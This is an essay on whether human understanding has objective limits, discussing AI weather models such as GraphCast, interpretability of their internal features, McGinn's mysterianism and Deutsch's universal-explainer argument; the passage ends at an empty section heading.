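# Whether There Are Objective Limits to Human Understanding of Complex Systems

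## What it would mean for a system to be beyond human understanding

Philosophers have long asked whether human understanding has objective limits. In 1872 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond argued that science would never discover the ultimate nature of matter and mind. The mathematician David Hilbert answered in 1900 that mathematics, at least, contains nothing unknowable. Biologists, psychologists and computer scientists have since joined the dispute, and they now also argue about artificial neural networks, which people design and rely on without being able to explain how the networks arrive at their results.

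A yes or no answer to whether a system is beyond human understanding is hard to interpret. Someone who believes that people will never understand consciousness might mean that they will never find the true theory of it, or that they will find the theory but be baffled by it. The claim might be about one person thinking alone, or about all of science, including its computers. And "never" might mean that understanding is impossible, or only that each step towards it is harder than the last.

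### Knowing, predicting, controlling and understanding

GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and calculates the state six hours ahead. Repeatedly feeding the output back in extends the forecast to ten days. The calculation passes through 16 layers. Each layer holds 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points around the globe (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*), which makes about 336 million numbers for a single six-hour step. A person reading one number per second, without sleep, would need more than ten years to get through them, so nobody follows GraphCast's calculation step by step.

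Models of this kind still forecast well. Google DeepMind's newer cyclone model forecasts a storm three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead, according to the company's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). By September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts of storm tracks that year had beaten even the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. The new model uses grid cells 28 kilometres across, although meteorologists had thought that forecasting a storm's strength required a very fine grid. Google DeepMind says that how the model can be so accurate at that resolution is an open research question.

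In 2025 the Hurricane Center, with the model's help, warned Jamaica early that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen fast. A forecaster who trusts a model with a good record can know that a storm will strengthen but have little idea why. Even knowing the cause of something may not be enough to understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the case of someone who learns from a reliable source that the Moon's gravity causes the tides. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that this person would keep asking questions until they saw how the cause produces the effect.

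Prediction is the ability to get a system's behaviour right repeatedly, and it can fail without warning. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast and other AI models with the leading European physics-based model, which solves equations for the motion of the air. The AI models mostly did better over the whole of 2020, but their average scores hid a weakness in forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. For these events, the physics-based model was more accurate at almost every forecast range, and the AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

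People can also control some of a system's behavior without understanding how the system produces it. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) found a pattern of activity inside GraphCast that tracks tropical cyclones. When they turned the pattern up or down during a forecast of Hurricane Ida, the predicted storm grew stronger or weaker. The biggest increase produced a runaway storm that could not occur in a real atmosphere, but smaller changes produced plausible storms. They did this without an account of how GraphCast produces a hurricane forecast, which they leave to future work.

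Understanding requires more than any of these. On several of the accounts that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, a person who understands something grasps how its parts depend on one another and can therefore handle unfamiliar cases. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of a new one and anticipate how changing one part will affect the rest. The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands, since conspiracy theorists have it too. On these accounts, someone who understood GraphCast could anticipate how a change in the weather, or in the network, would alter the forecast, and could explain why.

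A system can be within human understanding even if no one can follow every step of its operation. The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" for computer simulations in which "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, 2026). *Computer simulations in science and engineering* (2019) describes this more concretely, saying that a person who stopped the simulation and looked inside could not reconstruct how it had got there or predict what it would do next. Such opacity is common, and it applies to physics-based weather models as much as to GraphCast. Yet meteorologists know the equations behind a physics-based model and can often explain why its storms deepen.

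### Cognitive closure

The strongest claim in this area is cognitive closure. A mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if, because of how it is built, it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. The term comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn, who thinks human minds are closed to the explanation of consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, set out three conditions that a case of cognitive closure has to meet.

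1. **The source of the barrier lies in the mind.** People cannot observe anything past the edge of the visible universe, but neither could any other creature in the same place, however clever. If some natural processes are truly random, even a perfect mind could not foretell their outcomes. These are real limits on knowledge, and they reveal nothing about human brains.
2. **The barrier holds in principle.** Questions that go unanswered for lack of time, money or interest do not count. The linguist Noam Chomsky draws the same line between "problems", which people have not solved yet, and "mysteries", which they cannot solve.
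3. **Access is completely blocked.** People closed to a property cannot produce a true theory or description of it at all.

Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until a long-range forecast is worthless, whether a person or a machine makes it. This barrier comes from the atmosphere, so the failure to predict rain on a given day next year is not evidence about the human mind.

GraphCast does not come close to meeting the conditions. Researchers have already described parts of what happens inside it, so access is not completely blocked, and nobody has shown that the rest is out of reach in principle. According to Vlerick and Boudry, establishing closure would require showing that the problem is closed to all possible future science as well as to today's.

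### Having a theory and grasping it

*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) distinguishes representational access from imaginative understanding, and much of the argument over closure depends on this distinction. People have representational access to something if they can produce a true theory or an accurate model of it, whether or not it feels comprehensible. Imaginative understanding is an intuitive grasp of the theory, beyond the ability to write it down and calculate with it.

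One example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. A person can work out its properties without picturing it. Each corner has four coordinates, each either 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 corners. Four edges meet at every corner and every edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance between opposite corners is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, twice the length of a side. These results are easy to check, but it is doubtful that any mathematician can picture a tesseract as almost anyone can picture a cube.

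Access and grasp can come apart in either direction, which leaves four combinations:

| Can people reach the true theory? | Do they grasp a theory intuitively? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, the true one | An ordinary cube |
| Yes | No | The tesseract; on many physicists' view, quantum mechanics |
| No | Yes, but a false one | Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre |
| No | No, and the true one would baffle them if someone handed it over | Electrons, for a dog; consciousness, for people, if McGinn is right |

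Ptolemy's case is an imperfect fit, because later astronomers did find the true theory. It is in the table because it shows that a theory can make perfect sense and still be wrong. Vlerick and Boudry use the tesseract to argue against McGinn. They say that bewilderment is evidence that people lack an intuitive grasp, but that it does not follow that the true theory is out of their reach.

Neural networks are a somewhat difficult case for this distinction between access and grasp. Researchers can copy GraphCast exactly, and no model of the network could be more accurate than a perfect copy. Under a literal reading of the definition, they have full representational access to the network and lack only the grasp. Vlerick and Boudry would probably disagree, because they take representing to mean translating a thing's properties into an intelligible medium, and millions of unlabelled numbers are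 hardly that. But then access already includes some intelligibility, which makes it harder to separate from grasp. The distinction works well for the tesseract, whose theory fits on a page, but much less well when the only accurate theory anyone has is as big as the thing itself.

### Whose limit, and what kind

An unaided mind is a single brain working alone, while an extended mind is people working with writing, mathematics, instruments, computers and each other. Extended minds can understand much more. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, but physicists study it routinely. Boudry and colleagues point out that no scientist could model the climate in their head. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though the scientific community as a whole does. Limits on unaided minds are easy to find and mostly uninteresting, so a serious claim about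 the limits of human understanding has to be about extended minds.

If GraphCast counts as part of the extended mind of meteorology, then meteorology can already predict things that no meteorologist can explain. By the standard above, that is prediction without understanding. However much the tools contribute, understanding requires that a person, or a group collectively, be able to say what depends on what.

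Limits also differ in shape. A hard limit is a point past which no progress is possible; a soft limit is a steady rise in the cost of each further step. Boudry and colleagues compare the first to a wall and the second to a swamp, and they think the swamp far more likely. Forecasting shows what paying for progress looks like. Ferran Alet, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Hunt (2026), in *Ask a Scientist*, that meteorologists used to gain about one day of accuracy per decade, through better models, more satellites and more computing power. The company's AI models then gained about a decade's worth in one generation. A slow stretch can end when somebody finds a new method, which makes it risky to read a hard limit off a slowdown. (The gain was in prediction, of course. Understanding did not jump by a decade.)

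To be objective, a limit must also not depend on the tools, schooling or effort currently available. Humphreys's stricter notion of "essential" opacity may not meet this requirement. As quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), he calls a process essentially opaque to someone if knowing all its relevant elements is "impossible, given the nature of" that person. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) reads "impossible" as a practical matter of limited time, money and computing power. On that reading, a faster computer could make an essentially opaque system transparent, so the limit would not be objective.

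An objective limit can apply only to humans. For example, no amount of practice lets a person hear a dog whistle, though dogs hear it easily. Other limits, if they exist, would come from the system itself and apply to any mind. One candidate measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. This length does not depend on who is studying the object.

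### Neural networks and the attempt to explain them

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its parameters, 36.7 million of them in GraphCast, stay fixed while it runs and determine how each layer's numbers are calculated from the previous layer's. The numbers that change with each input are called activations. GraphCast uses the same parameters to process today's weather and tomorrow's, but the activations differ.

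A training program, rather than a person, sets the network's parameters. It starts with arbitrary values, has the network make a prediction, and measures how far the prediction is from what happened. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error, and the program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. Repeating this over some four decades of weather records produced GraphCast. The procedure is well understood, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students often write it themselves in a first course. The resulting network is harder to understand, because no programmer wrote a rule for hurricanes that someone could look up. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that even full access to the learning process leaves it hard to understand.

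Mechanistic interpretability research explains a network's behaviour by identifying its internal parts and how they interact. Neurons, the single positions in the network's list of activations, are awkward units for this because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity, usually spread over many neurons, that stand for some property of the input or of the network's own reasoning.

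A common tool for finding these features is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. MacMillan and Ouellette write this as **v** ≈ W**α** + **b**, where **v** is the list of 512 activations at one point on the globe, each column of W is the pattern for one feature, **α** records how active each feature is, and **b** is a constant. Their autoencoder had 4,096 features but could use only 32 at any one point, which pushes it towards patterns that each have a recognisable role. One of these was the cyclone feature that MacMillan and Ouellette turned up and down. As a cyclone detector, it scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed storms and false alarms, while the best single neuron scored 0.01.

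Besides identifying features, a mechanistic explanation would trace which features act on which others, from the input to the forecast, and it would have to be reproducible. Liu and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast, changing only the random starting point, and got different features each time. In every run, information about a cyclone's position, strength and pressure pattern was spread across several features, but those features differed between runs, as did how well the best of them matched the storm's position.

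## The view that human minds have fixed boundaries

Several prominent philosophers and scientists think that understanding some parts of nature takes concepts that no human mind can form. In 1991 the philosopher Owen Flanagan named them the "new mysterians", after the rock band Question Mark and the Mysterians. They include Noam Chomsky, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the philosophers Jerry Fodor, Thomas Nagel and Colin McGinn. Most of them argue only that there must be limits somewhere, but McGinn also identifies a specific one. He thinks people will never understand how the brain produces consciousness.

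### Why a mind would have limits at all

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), Chomsky argues that we should expect human thought to have inborn limits, as the body does. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also keep it from growing wings, and an animal with a mammal's eyes cannot also have an insect's. Similarly, rats never learn a maze whose correct turns come at prime-numbered junctions, however long the training, because they lack the concept of a prime, and people cannot navigate as ants and bees do. Chomsky thinks people should be grateful for their limits, since having any abilities at all means having limits too. He adds that a creature with no inborn constraints would be worse off, a "shapeless amoeboid creature" that took its form from the accidents of its surroundings.

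Chomsky applies the same reasoning to science. Endlessly many hypotheses fit any set of observations, yet scientists find good ones. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce concluded that the mind considers only a narrow range of "admissible hypotheses". In *What Kind of Creatures Are We?*, Chomsky takes this range to be part of our biology, and elsewhere he calls the ability behind it the science-forming faculty. His "mysteries" are matters on which the truth falls outside this range, though a differently built mind might find them easy. He expects the faculty to limit both the questions people can ask and the answers they can reach.

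Chomsky calls all this a "truism", and as a general claim about brains it nearly is. But he describes the boundary less firmly when he writes that some ideas may be "too remote in some accessibility hierarchy to be accessible in fact". This is a soft limit, since better teaching or a lucky accident could bring a remote idea closer. He also grants that people sometimes use instruments to match the feats of ants and bees, so limits on the brain alone don't determine what people can do with tools. In *Part 5* (2020) of an interview with the linguist Idan Landau, Chomsky said that people should keep pushing against their limits and try to find them by experiment.

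Fodor came to a similar conclusion from the theory of learning. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that even a psychological theory on which the mind starts out almost blank has to include some built-in structure, since something has to do the learning. Whatever that structure is, it will restrict the concepts the mind can acquire. Fodor called this "epistemic boundedness", and he doubted that anyone could give a coherent account of a mind without it.

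McGinn illustrates such a restriction with a mind that gets all its ideas by copying what it perceives, as David Hume thought human minds do. This mind could notice that gas in a sealed container pushes harder on the walls when heated, and it could wonder why. But it could never arrive at the explanation, which involves molecules that nobody perceives. The physical world would permanently baffle it, even though gases are not inherently mysterious. Human minds don't have this particular restriction, but McGinn argues that they too have a particular structure, and that nobody has shown it is good enough for every problem.

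Natural selection is another reason to expect limits. Pinker argued in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that human brains evolved to solve problems that mattered to our ancestors' survival, not to understand the ultimate nature of things. Ten years later he wrote in *Time* that brains cannot hold a hundred numbers in memory or visualise seven-dimensional space, and perhaps cannot grasp intuitively why brain activity feels like anything from the inside. He called this a bet that he could lose if a future Darwin or Einstein explained consciousness. The first two examples are limits of the unaided mind, since people can write down a hundred numbers and mathematicians routinely calculate in seven dimensions.

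McGinn now prefers the evolutionary explanation to Chomsky's. In 1989 he suggested, following Chomsky, that the faculties that make people good at understanding matter may make them bad at understanding mind. In a later, undated essay, *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he sees no reason why being good at knowing one thing should make anyone bad at knowing another. Brains use a lot of resources, he says, and evolution does not favor knowledge that is merely nice to have. He admits in a note that people know many useless things anyway, as by-products of useful faculties. This large exception includes number theory, which did nothing for anyone's survival on the savannah, so we cannot tell from the evolutionary argument how far the by-products extend.

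In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel argues that reality may contain things that humans could never conceive. If everyone had the mind of a nine-year-old for life, nobody could understand general relativity, but it would still be true. More capable beings might see us as we would see those people. Nagel argues only that inconceivable truths are possible, and gives no examples. He is more hopeful than McGinn about understanding consciousness, and has speculated that people might learn to describe an experience in terms that someone who had never had it could follow.

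### McGinn's argument about consciousness

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn tries to show that the mind-body problem is an actual case of this general possibility. He accepts that centuries of failure to solve it are "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", so he needs an argument that the failure is permanent. It goes roughly as follows.

1. A mind can be cognitively closed to a property that is perfectly real: electrons exist, whatever monkeys can think about.
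2. Some natural property of the brain, which McGinn calls P, explains consciousness. Brain states cause conscious states, and he rejects both miracles and inexplicable brute facts. The origin of life must likewise have had a natural explanation, whether or not anyone could find it.
3. Introspection cannot reach P. It acquaints people with pain or with the look of yellow, but not with how the brain produces them. It also gives people concepts only of experiences like their own. They cannot conceive what echolocation is like for a bat, so they could not grasp a theory that explained the bat's experience along with theirs.
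4. Observing the brain cannot reach P. The senses present things in space, with shapes and positions. McGinn invites his readers to imagine any property of this kind that would make it clear why a brain is conscious, and he predicts that they will fail.
5. Theorising from observations of the brain cannot reach P. People came to the idea of a molecule by thinking of something like a visible object, only smaller. In general, he says, they introduce a theoretical concept only when the data call for it. Physical data never call for consciousness, so they never call for the property that explains it.
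6. These are the only routes to P, so human minds are closed to it.

McGinn's book *Problems in Philosophy* (1993) adds a conjecture about the cause. As Vlerick and Boudry describe it, he thinks that people understand things by combining simple elements under laws, which he calls "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings", or CALM. Chemistry fits this pattern, since a molecule's properties follow from its atoms and how they bond. McGinn claims that conscious states are not combinations of brain parts in this sense. He gives the same diagnosis for the self, meaning, knowledge and, surprisingly, free will. In 1989 he had said that the concept of free will was incoherent and that no unknowable property would rescue it. He went from classing free will as a confusion to classing it as a mystery in four years, so it must be hard to tell the two apart.

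Despite the label, the view is naturalist. Older mysterians were dualists, who thought the mind had nonnatural properties and operated by nonnatural principles. McGinn thinks the true theory of consciousness would be as ordinary as an account of how the liver makes bile. It might even be simple, since consciousness evolved early and is common among animals. In *Mysterianism Revisited*, he calls the mysteries of nature "facts of human psychology", meaning that people are baffled because of how their minds work, not because anything strange is going on in the brain. He thinks this removes the philosophical worry, although the scientific problem stays unsolved.

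The argument has at least two gaps. The first is that in step 5 McGinn considers only data about the brain. Scientists who study consciousness also ask people what they are experiencing, and they could look for a theory that explains both kinds of data together. McGinn cannot reply that evidence from perception and evidence from introspection cannot be combined, because later in the paper he calls that idea "suspiciously empiricist".

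Step 6 is no more secure. McGinn suggests that the problem might be solved by a mind that formed all its concepts the way people form mathematical ones, which seem to come from neither perception nor introspection. If they do, people already have a third way of forming concepts. Perhaps a mind would have to form every concept that way to grasp P, but McGinn does not show this, and physicists have learned a great deal by combining mathematics with observation.

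In an undergraduate thesis, *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* (2017), Juraj Bevandić suggests that people are "conceptually" closed to an explanation of consciousness for now, and that progress on another problem may supply the missing concept. As a parallel, the philosopher Paul Churchland sets out eleven arguments that light could not be merely physical, all of which the electromagnetic theory of light shows to be wrong. This does not show that consciousness will also be explained physically.

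### Dogs, rats and prime numbers

Most people find the comparison with animals more persuasive than any argument about concept formation. *Are there "mysteries" that will forever baffle us?* (Boudry, 2017) summarises the argument that some things must lie beyond people for good, just as primes and polyphonic music lie beyond dogs. To have the concept of a prime, a dog would need to see that twelve biscuits can be shared out equally in several ways, while thirteen can only be left in one pile or dealt out singly, and no amount of training seems likely to teach it that.

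Some of McGinn's comparisons are weaker than this one. He likens people facing the mind-body problem to five-year-olds facing relativity theory, but five-year-olds can grow up to understand relativity. He also asks how it would have sounded to claim that Cro-Magnons could know everything. Cro-Magnons were *Homo sapiens*, with brains as large as ours. They couldn't do physics because they lacked writing, mathematics and teachers, and a Cro-Magnon baby raised today could presumably study it. That example supports the view that aids to thought keep moving the boundary. The dog is a better example for McGinn, since dogs have lived among people for thousands of years without learning any arithmetic.

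The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects that dogs cannot even ask about prime numbers, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (Demircioglu, 2016) quotes a further argument, about language, from Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*. Dennett argues that if people can in principle understand every sentence of English, they should be able to understand sentences in sequence. A library of every possible book would have to include the best account of consciousness that can be written in under five hundred pages of short grammatical sentences.

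Dennett's library must contain a best account, but that account could still be a bad one. The library is certain to contain a good account only if English can express one and readers can follow it, which is the point in dispute. Chomsky makes a related reply to the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that progress in explanation has no bounds. He argues that something infinite can still leave things out, just as the infinite set of English sentences includes no Greek ones.

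Uriah Kriegel (2003) turned Dennett's objection into a stricter argument, which Bevandić sets out in detail. Kriegel argues that understanding a question means knowing what would count as an answer. Someone who understands "What is John's weight?" may wrongly reply "150 pounds" but will not reply "yes". The possible answers define the question. So if people could not conceive of any possible solution to the mind-body problem, they would not understand the problem, and McGinn could not justifiably draw conclusions about it. Kriegel regards the link between posing a problem and being able to formulate its solution as "a conceptual truth, not a substantive claim".

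In *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, Demircioglu replies to Kriegel, arguing that knowing what sort of thing would answer a question takes much less than grasping the answer. A child can understand the question "Where is it?" even though some possible answers would take advanced physics to follow. A colour-blind person can understand the question "What is it like to see red?" without being able to form the answer. The same seems to hold in Kriegel's own example, where a person can know that the answer will be a number of pounds without being able to count to 150.

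Kriegel's fallback argument is that people who do not really understand the problem should study it further before declaring it insoluble. Demircioglu replies that a poor grasp of the problem is what closure predicts. McGinn takes up this idea in *Interrogative Closure*. He argues that when people say the mind "depends on" or "emerges from" the brain, they are borrowing words from cases such as liquids and crystals, and that they may have no concept of the real relation. On his account, they only half-understand the question and cannot formulate it clearly.

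Demircioglu also defends the comparison with animals. Some animals are colour-blind for reasons unrelated to their inability to ask questions, which Demircioglu calls non-linguistic closure. If animals can be closed to a property for reasons unconnected with language, then having language does not guarantee that people are open to everything. Demircioglu aims only to make human closure a hypothesis worth taking seriously, much as the philosopher Thomas Reid argued for life on other planets from their likeness to the Earth.

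The defence succeeds at that, but it does little to support McGinn's claim about consciousness. Colour blindness limits perception and experience, and a colour-blind scientist can still learn everything in the textbooks about wavelengths and the retina. McGinn needs an example of a creature that can pose a problem clearly but cannot grasp the *theory* that solves it, and neither colour-blind animals nor dogs fit that description.

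There might also be problems that people cannot formulate, even poorly. The physicist David Wolpert explores this possibility in a 2022 essay, *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?* A single-celled organism has no concept of a question, and Wolpert asks whether people might lack some equally basic tool of thought. He also asks whether it matters that all human mathematics and science consist of finite strings of symbols. Kriegel's objection does not apply to such problems because nobody claims to understand them, but for the same reason nobody can give an example of one.

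### From bafflement to closure

Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of equivocating on the word "understanding", which can mean either representational access or an intuitive grasp. McGinn concludes that people can never have the true theory of consciousness. His evidence, according to Vlerick and Boudry, is that people cannot make sense of the link between mind and brain. In McGinn's words, the "head spins in theoretical disarray". Marzęda (2021) also concludes that the problem of mysterianism rests on an equivocation.

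Physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to describe the behaviour of subatomic particles accurately, yet find it impossible to imagine a particle in two places at once. Vlerick and Boudry cite a remark attributed to Richard Feynman that anyone who thinks they understand quantum mechanics does not understand it. McGinn accepts that people have access to such theories in physics, so he would need a special reason to deny that they could have an equally baffling theory of consciousness.

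The charge is fair to step 4 of McGinn's argument, where he tests whether any property we can imagine would relieve the sense of mystery. It is less fair to step 5, which is about where concepts come from and would hold even if nobody felt baffled. Vlerick and Boudry write as though McGinn never considers how scientists form hypotheses, but he does in the 1989 paper. The problem with step 5 is that, as described earlier, it leaves out what people report about their experience. Without step 5, the argument rests mostly on the feeling of bafflement.

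McGinn's later writings are in tension with one another. One of the tenets in *Mysterianism Revisited* is that understanding a theory differs from understanding what the theory is about, which is close to his critics' own distinction. Another is that perhaps "nothing in nature is fully intelligible to us". If that is so, gravity is a mystery too, yet physicists have a very good theory of it, so a mystery of this kind does not stop anyone from finding the true theory. Chomsky is comfortable with this result. He reads Newton's physics as an intelligible theory of an unintelligible world, and his *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009) takes its title from Hume's remarks about Newton.

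Yet McGinn still holds the stronger view. Kuhn summarizes McGinn's position in *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, and McGinn checked the summary in June 2026. He holds that the mind has a real underlying nature that people cannot discover, and he compares this failure to a blind spot. This account describes closure but gives someone who doubted the 1989 argument no new reason to change their mind.

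He has also widened the term. *Cognitive Closure Generalized* counts short-term memory, limited attention, overlong sentences and endless decimals as kinds of closure. Writing or a computer can ease most of these limits, so they fall short of the complete and principled barrier that Vlerick and Boudry require. The essay describes closure as "de facto not de jure", but this need not be a concession, because an accident of evolution could still limit everyone who has a human brain.

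The general claim that some truths are beyond human understanding holds up better than the claim that particular problems are. Human brains have a definite structure, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it could accommodate every truth. Even the critics mostly agree. Kriegel says that no one can presume that an evolved mind is free of all principled ignorance, and Vlerick and Boudry say in a note that they have not shown that the mind is open, even to the problems on McGinn's list.

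But nobody has shown that consciousness, or any other problem people can name, lies beyond the boundary, and the arguments from biology don't establish where the boundary is. To show that a particular problem lies beyond it, someone would have to know which concepts people could ever invent. The truths beyond it might also be ones of little interest to science, such as exactly how the world smells to a dog.

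### Systems that are merely complex

McGinn's argument is about consciousness, and it does not carry over to systems that are hard only because they are complicated. He writes that what makes the mind-body problem hard is "not the size of the problem but its type". In his view, larger brains would not help our descendants if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. In the recent work that Kuhn describes, McGinn separates objective difficulty, which grows with complexity, from subjective difficulty, which depends on who is trying to understand. He says language is objectively harder than consciousness, but people understand it better.

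By that standard, GraphCast looks like a good candidate for human understanding. It consists of simple parts that combine by exact rules of arithmetic, which is the pattern human minds are suited to, according to the CALM conjecture. Someone who accepted everything McGinn says about consciousness could still expect people to understand a neural network, given enough time and effort.

McGinn does touch on size in one sentence of the 1989 paper, where he remarks that people could not grasp any theory that required them "to transcend the finiteness of our cognitive capacities". He does not develop the point, and it needs a different kind of support, namely evidence about how much people can hold in mind, how far tools extend that, and whether a complicated system has a short description.

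Fodor's and Chomsky's arguments apply to networks in another way. Training might lead a network to rely on a distinction that people cannot form a concept of. That would be a case of cognitive closure, but it would have little to do with complexity, because a small network could contain such a distinction even if a network with billions of parameters did not.

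## The view that human understanding has no fixed boundary

The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can reach any explanation that any other mind could. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick and the physicist Taner Edis argue more cautiously that people keep extending their minds with tools and with one another, so nobody can say where this will stop. Deutsch's argument would rule out limits altogether if it worked, while theirs is a reason not to believe in any particular limit.

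### Rees's chimpanzee and Deutsch's pencil

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as Einstein's ideas would baffle a chimpanzee. In the version that Gizmodo published, he gives a unified theory of physics and a full understanding of consciousness as possible examples. He left open the possibility that such questions could eventually be answered, since humans "need not be the culmination of the evolutionary tree".

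Deutsch rejects Rees's view in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a passage that appears in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. If the trouble is that human brains are too slow or have too little memory, he argues, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If the trouble is something that no machine could remedy, he takes Rees to be saying that part of the world has no explanation, which he calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He considers belief in a realm that only superhumans can explain no better than belief in the Greek myths.

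The science journalist John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, answers that Rees has the more scientific view, for much the same evolutionary reason as Pinker. In Nautilus' *Are We Important to the Universe?* (2013), however, Deutsch says that genes can hold knowledge only of things that affected whether they spread, so evolution by itself could never produce knowledge of quasars. Explanations are not tied to survival in this way, and people do know about quasars.

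The charge of supernaturalism is harder to defend. Rees says only that human brains might not be able to grasp the explanation for these parts of reality, not that there is none. Even McGinn, whose view is much stronger than Rees's, is a naturalist. The charge would be correct only if people could reach an explanation for everything that has one, which is what Deutsch is trying to establish. He therefore needs the first half of his reply, about speed and memory, to cover every case.

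### From computing to understanding

For that he relies on the theory of computation. Laid out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough memory and time.
2. Brains are physical objects, and a universal computer can reproduce whatever a physical object does. All thinking is therefore computation, whether a person, an alien or a machine does it.
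3. People can act as universal computers.
4. So people, with enough memory and time, can carry out every computation that another mind carries out when it thinks.
5. So people can understand everything that another mind can understand.
6. Other minds could be ahead only in speed and memory, and people can use the same technology to catch up.

The first step goes back to Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s. Turing imagined a simple machine roughly equivalent to a modern computer with unlimited memory, as Nielsen explains in *Interesting problems*. The second step depends on physics. In the investor Naval Ravikant's interview *Deutsch Files III*, Deutsch says he has proved that Turing's conjecture holds in physics if quantum theory is true. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) gives two reasons for the third step. Turing modelled his machine on a human clerk who calculates by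 following rules, and many people learn to operate provably universal systems, some with fewer than two dozen rules.

Step 5 is where "can carry out the computation" becomes "can understand it". In Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) the change happens between one sentence and the next. He first writes that any computer with a universal set of basic operations "can emulate the computations of any other". Then he writes: "Hence human brains can think anything that AGIs can". (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would be a machine that thinks as generally as a person does.)

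But someone who carries out a program by hand may have no idea what it is about. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese in a room, using a rule book to answer questions in Chinese. The answers are perfect, but the person understands none of them. A common response is that the whole system of person, rules and paper understands Chinese. Even if that is true, it doesn't help Deutsch. If someone spent a billion years emulating an alien physicist with a pencil, the system might understand alien physics while the person knew no more than before. A contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says much the same of a child in kindergarten, who could learn each operation of Boolean logic but have "no idea why he'd be doing any of it".

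Deutsch distinguishes understanding a theory from being able to write down its equations. He told Naval Ravikant that Hilbert heard Einstein lecture, went home and wrote down the equations of general relativity, but did not understand them. Because his argument therefore needs more than computation, Deutsch adds the premise that the ability to make explanations is also all or nothing. He thinks a creature either lacks this ability or is a "universal explainer", able to explain whatever can be explained, and that our ancestors became universal explainers in a single jump.

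This premise has far less support than step 1. Mathematicians can define a universal computer exactly and prove that a given machine is one, but nobody can yet do either for a universal explainer. In the book, Deutsch allows that there might be levels in between and only "tentatively" assumes that there are none. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which adapts his idea to neural networks, leaves the proof to future work.

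In *David Deutsch* (2022), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tests the premise against a literacy survey in which more than a fifth of Americans scored at the lowest level, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip. He asks Deutsch whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answers that, brain damage aside, they lack the background and the motivation, not the capacity, just as an English speaker may never learn Mandarin because they don't want to enough. Deutsch may well be right about most of them. But his theory can always attribute a failure to understand to background or motivation, so no such failure counts against it. Deutsch accepts that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble, which he calls a philosophical theory.

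He also tells Patel, in answer to Rees, that if some concept needed a special piece of brain that people do not have, engineers could build a device that did the same job and connect it to the other neurons. Someone born without the part of the brain needed for love could likewise feel love once they had the device. He guesses that even an ape's brain could run a human mind, after intricate changes to its neurons. But this answer concedes more than it seems to, because by that standard chimpanzees can understand quantum theory too, and Rees was talking about chimpanzees as they are. McGinn could also agree that people with different brains might solve the mind-body problem. Deutsch would presumably say that people, unlike apes, can acquire new ideas by learning and need no surgery. That reply repeats the claim about universal explainers, and his case depends on it.

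The theory of computation supports this view against Fodor, who held that any structure a mind starts with restricts the concepts it can acquire. *The end of radical concept nativism* accepts this for weaker systems. A mind with only the power of predicate logic, the logic of "all" and "some", could express some concepts but not others. A universal system also starts with a fixed structure, yet it can express every possible computation. If concepts are computations, a mind can have a definite inborn structure without any concept being closed to it. But a person could make little use of a concept that takes a billion symbols to write out.

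### Finite memory and short lives

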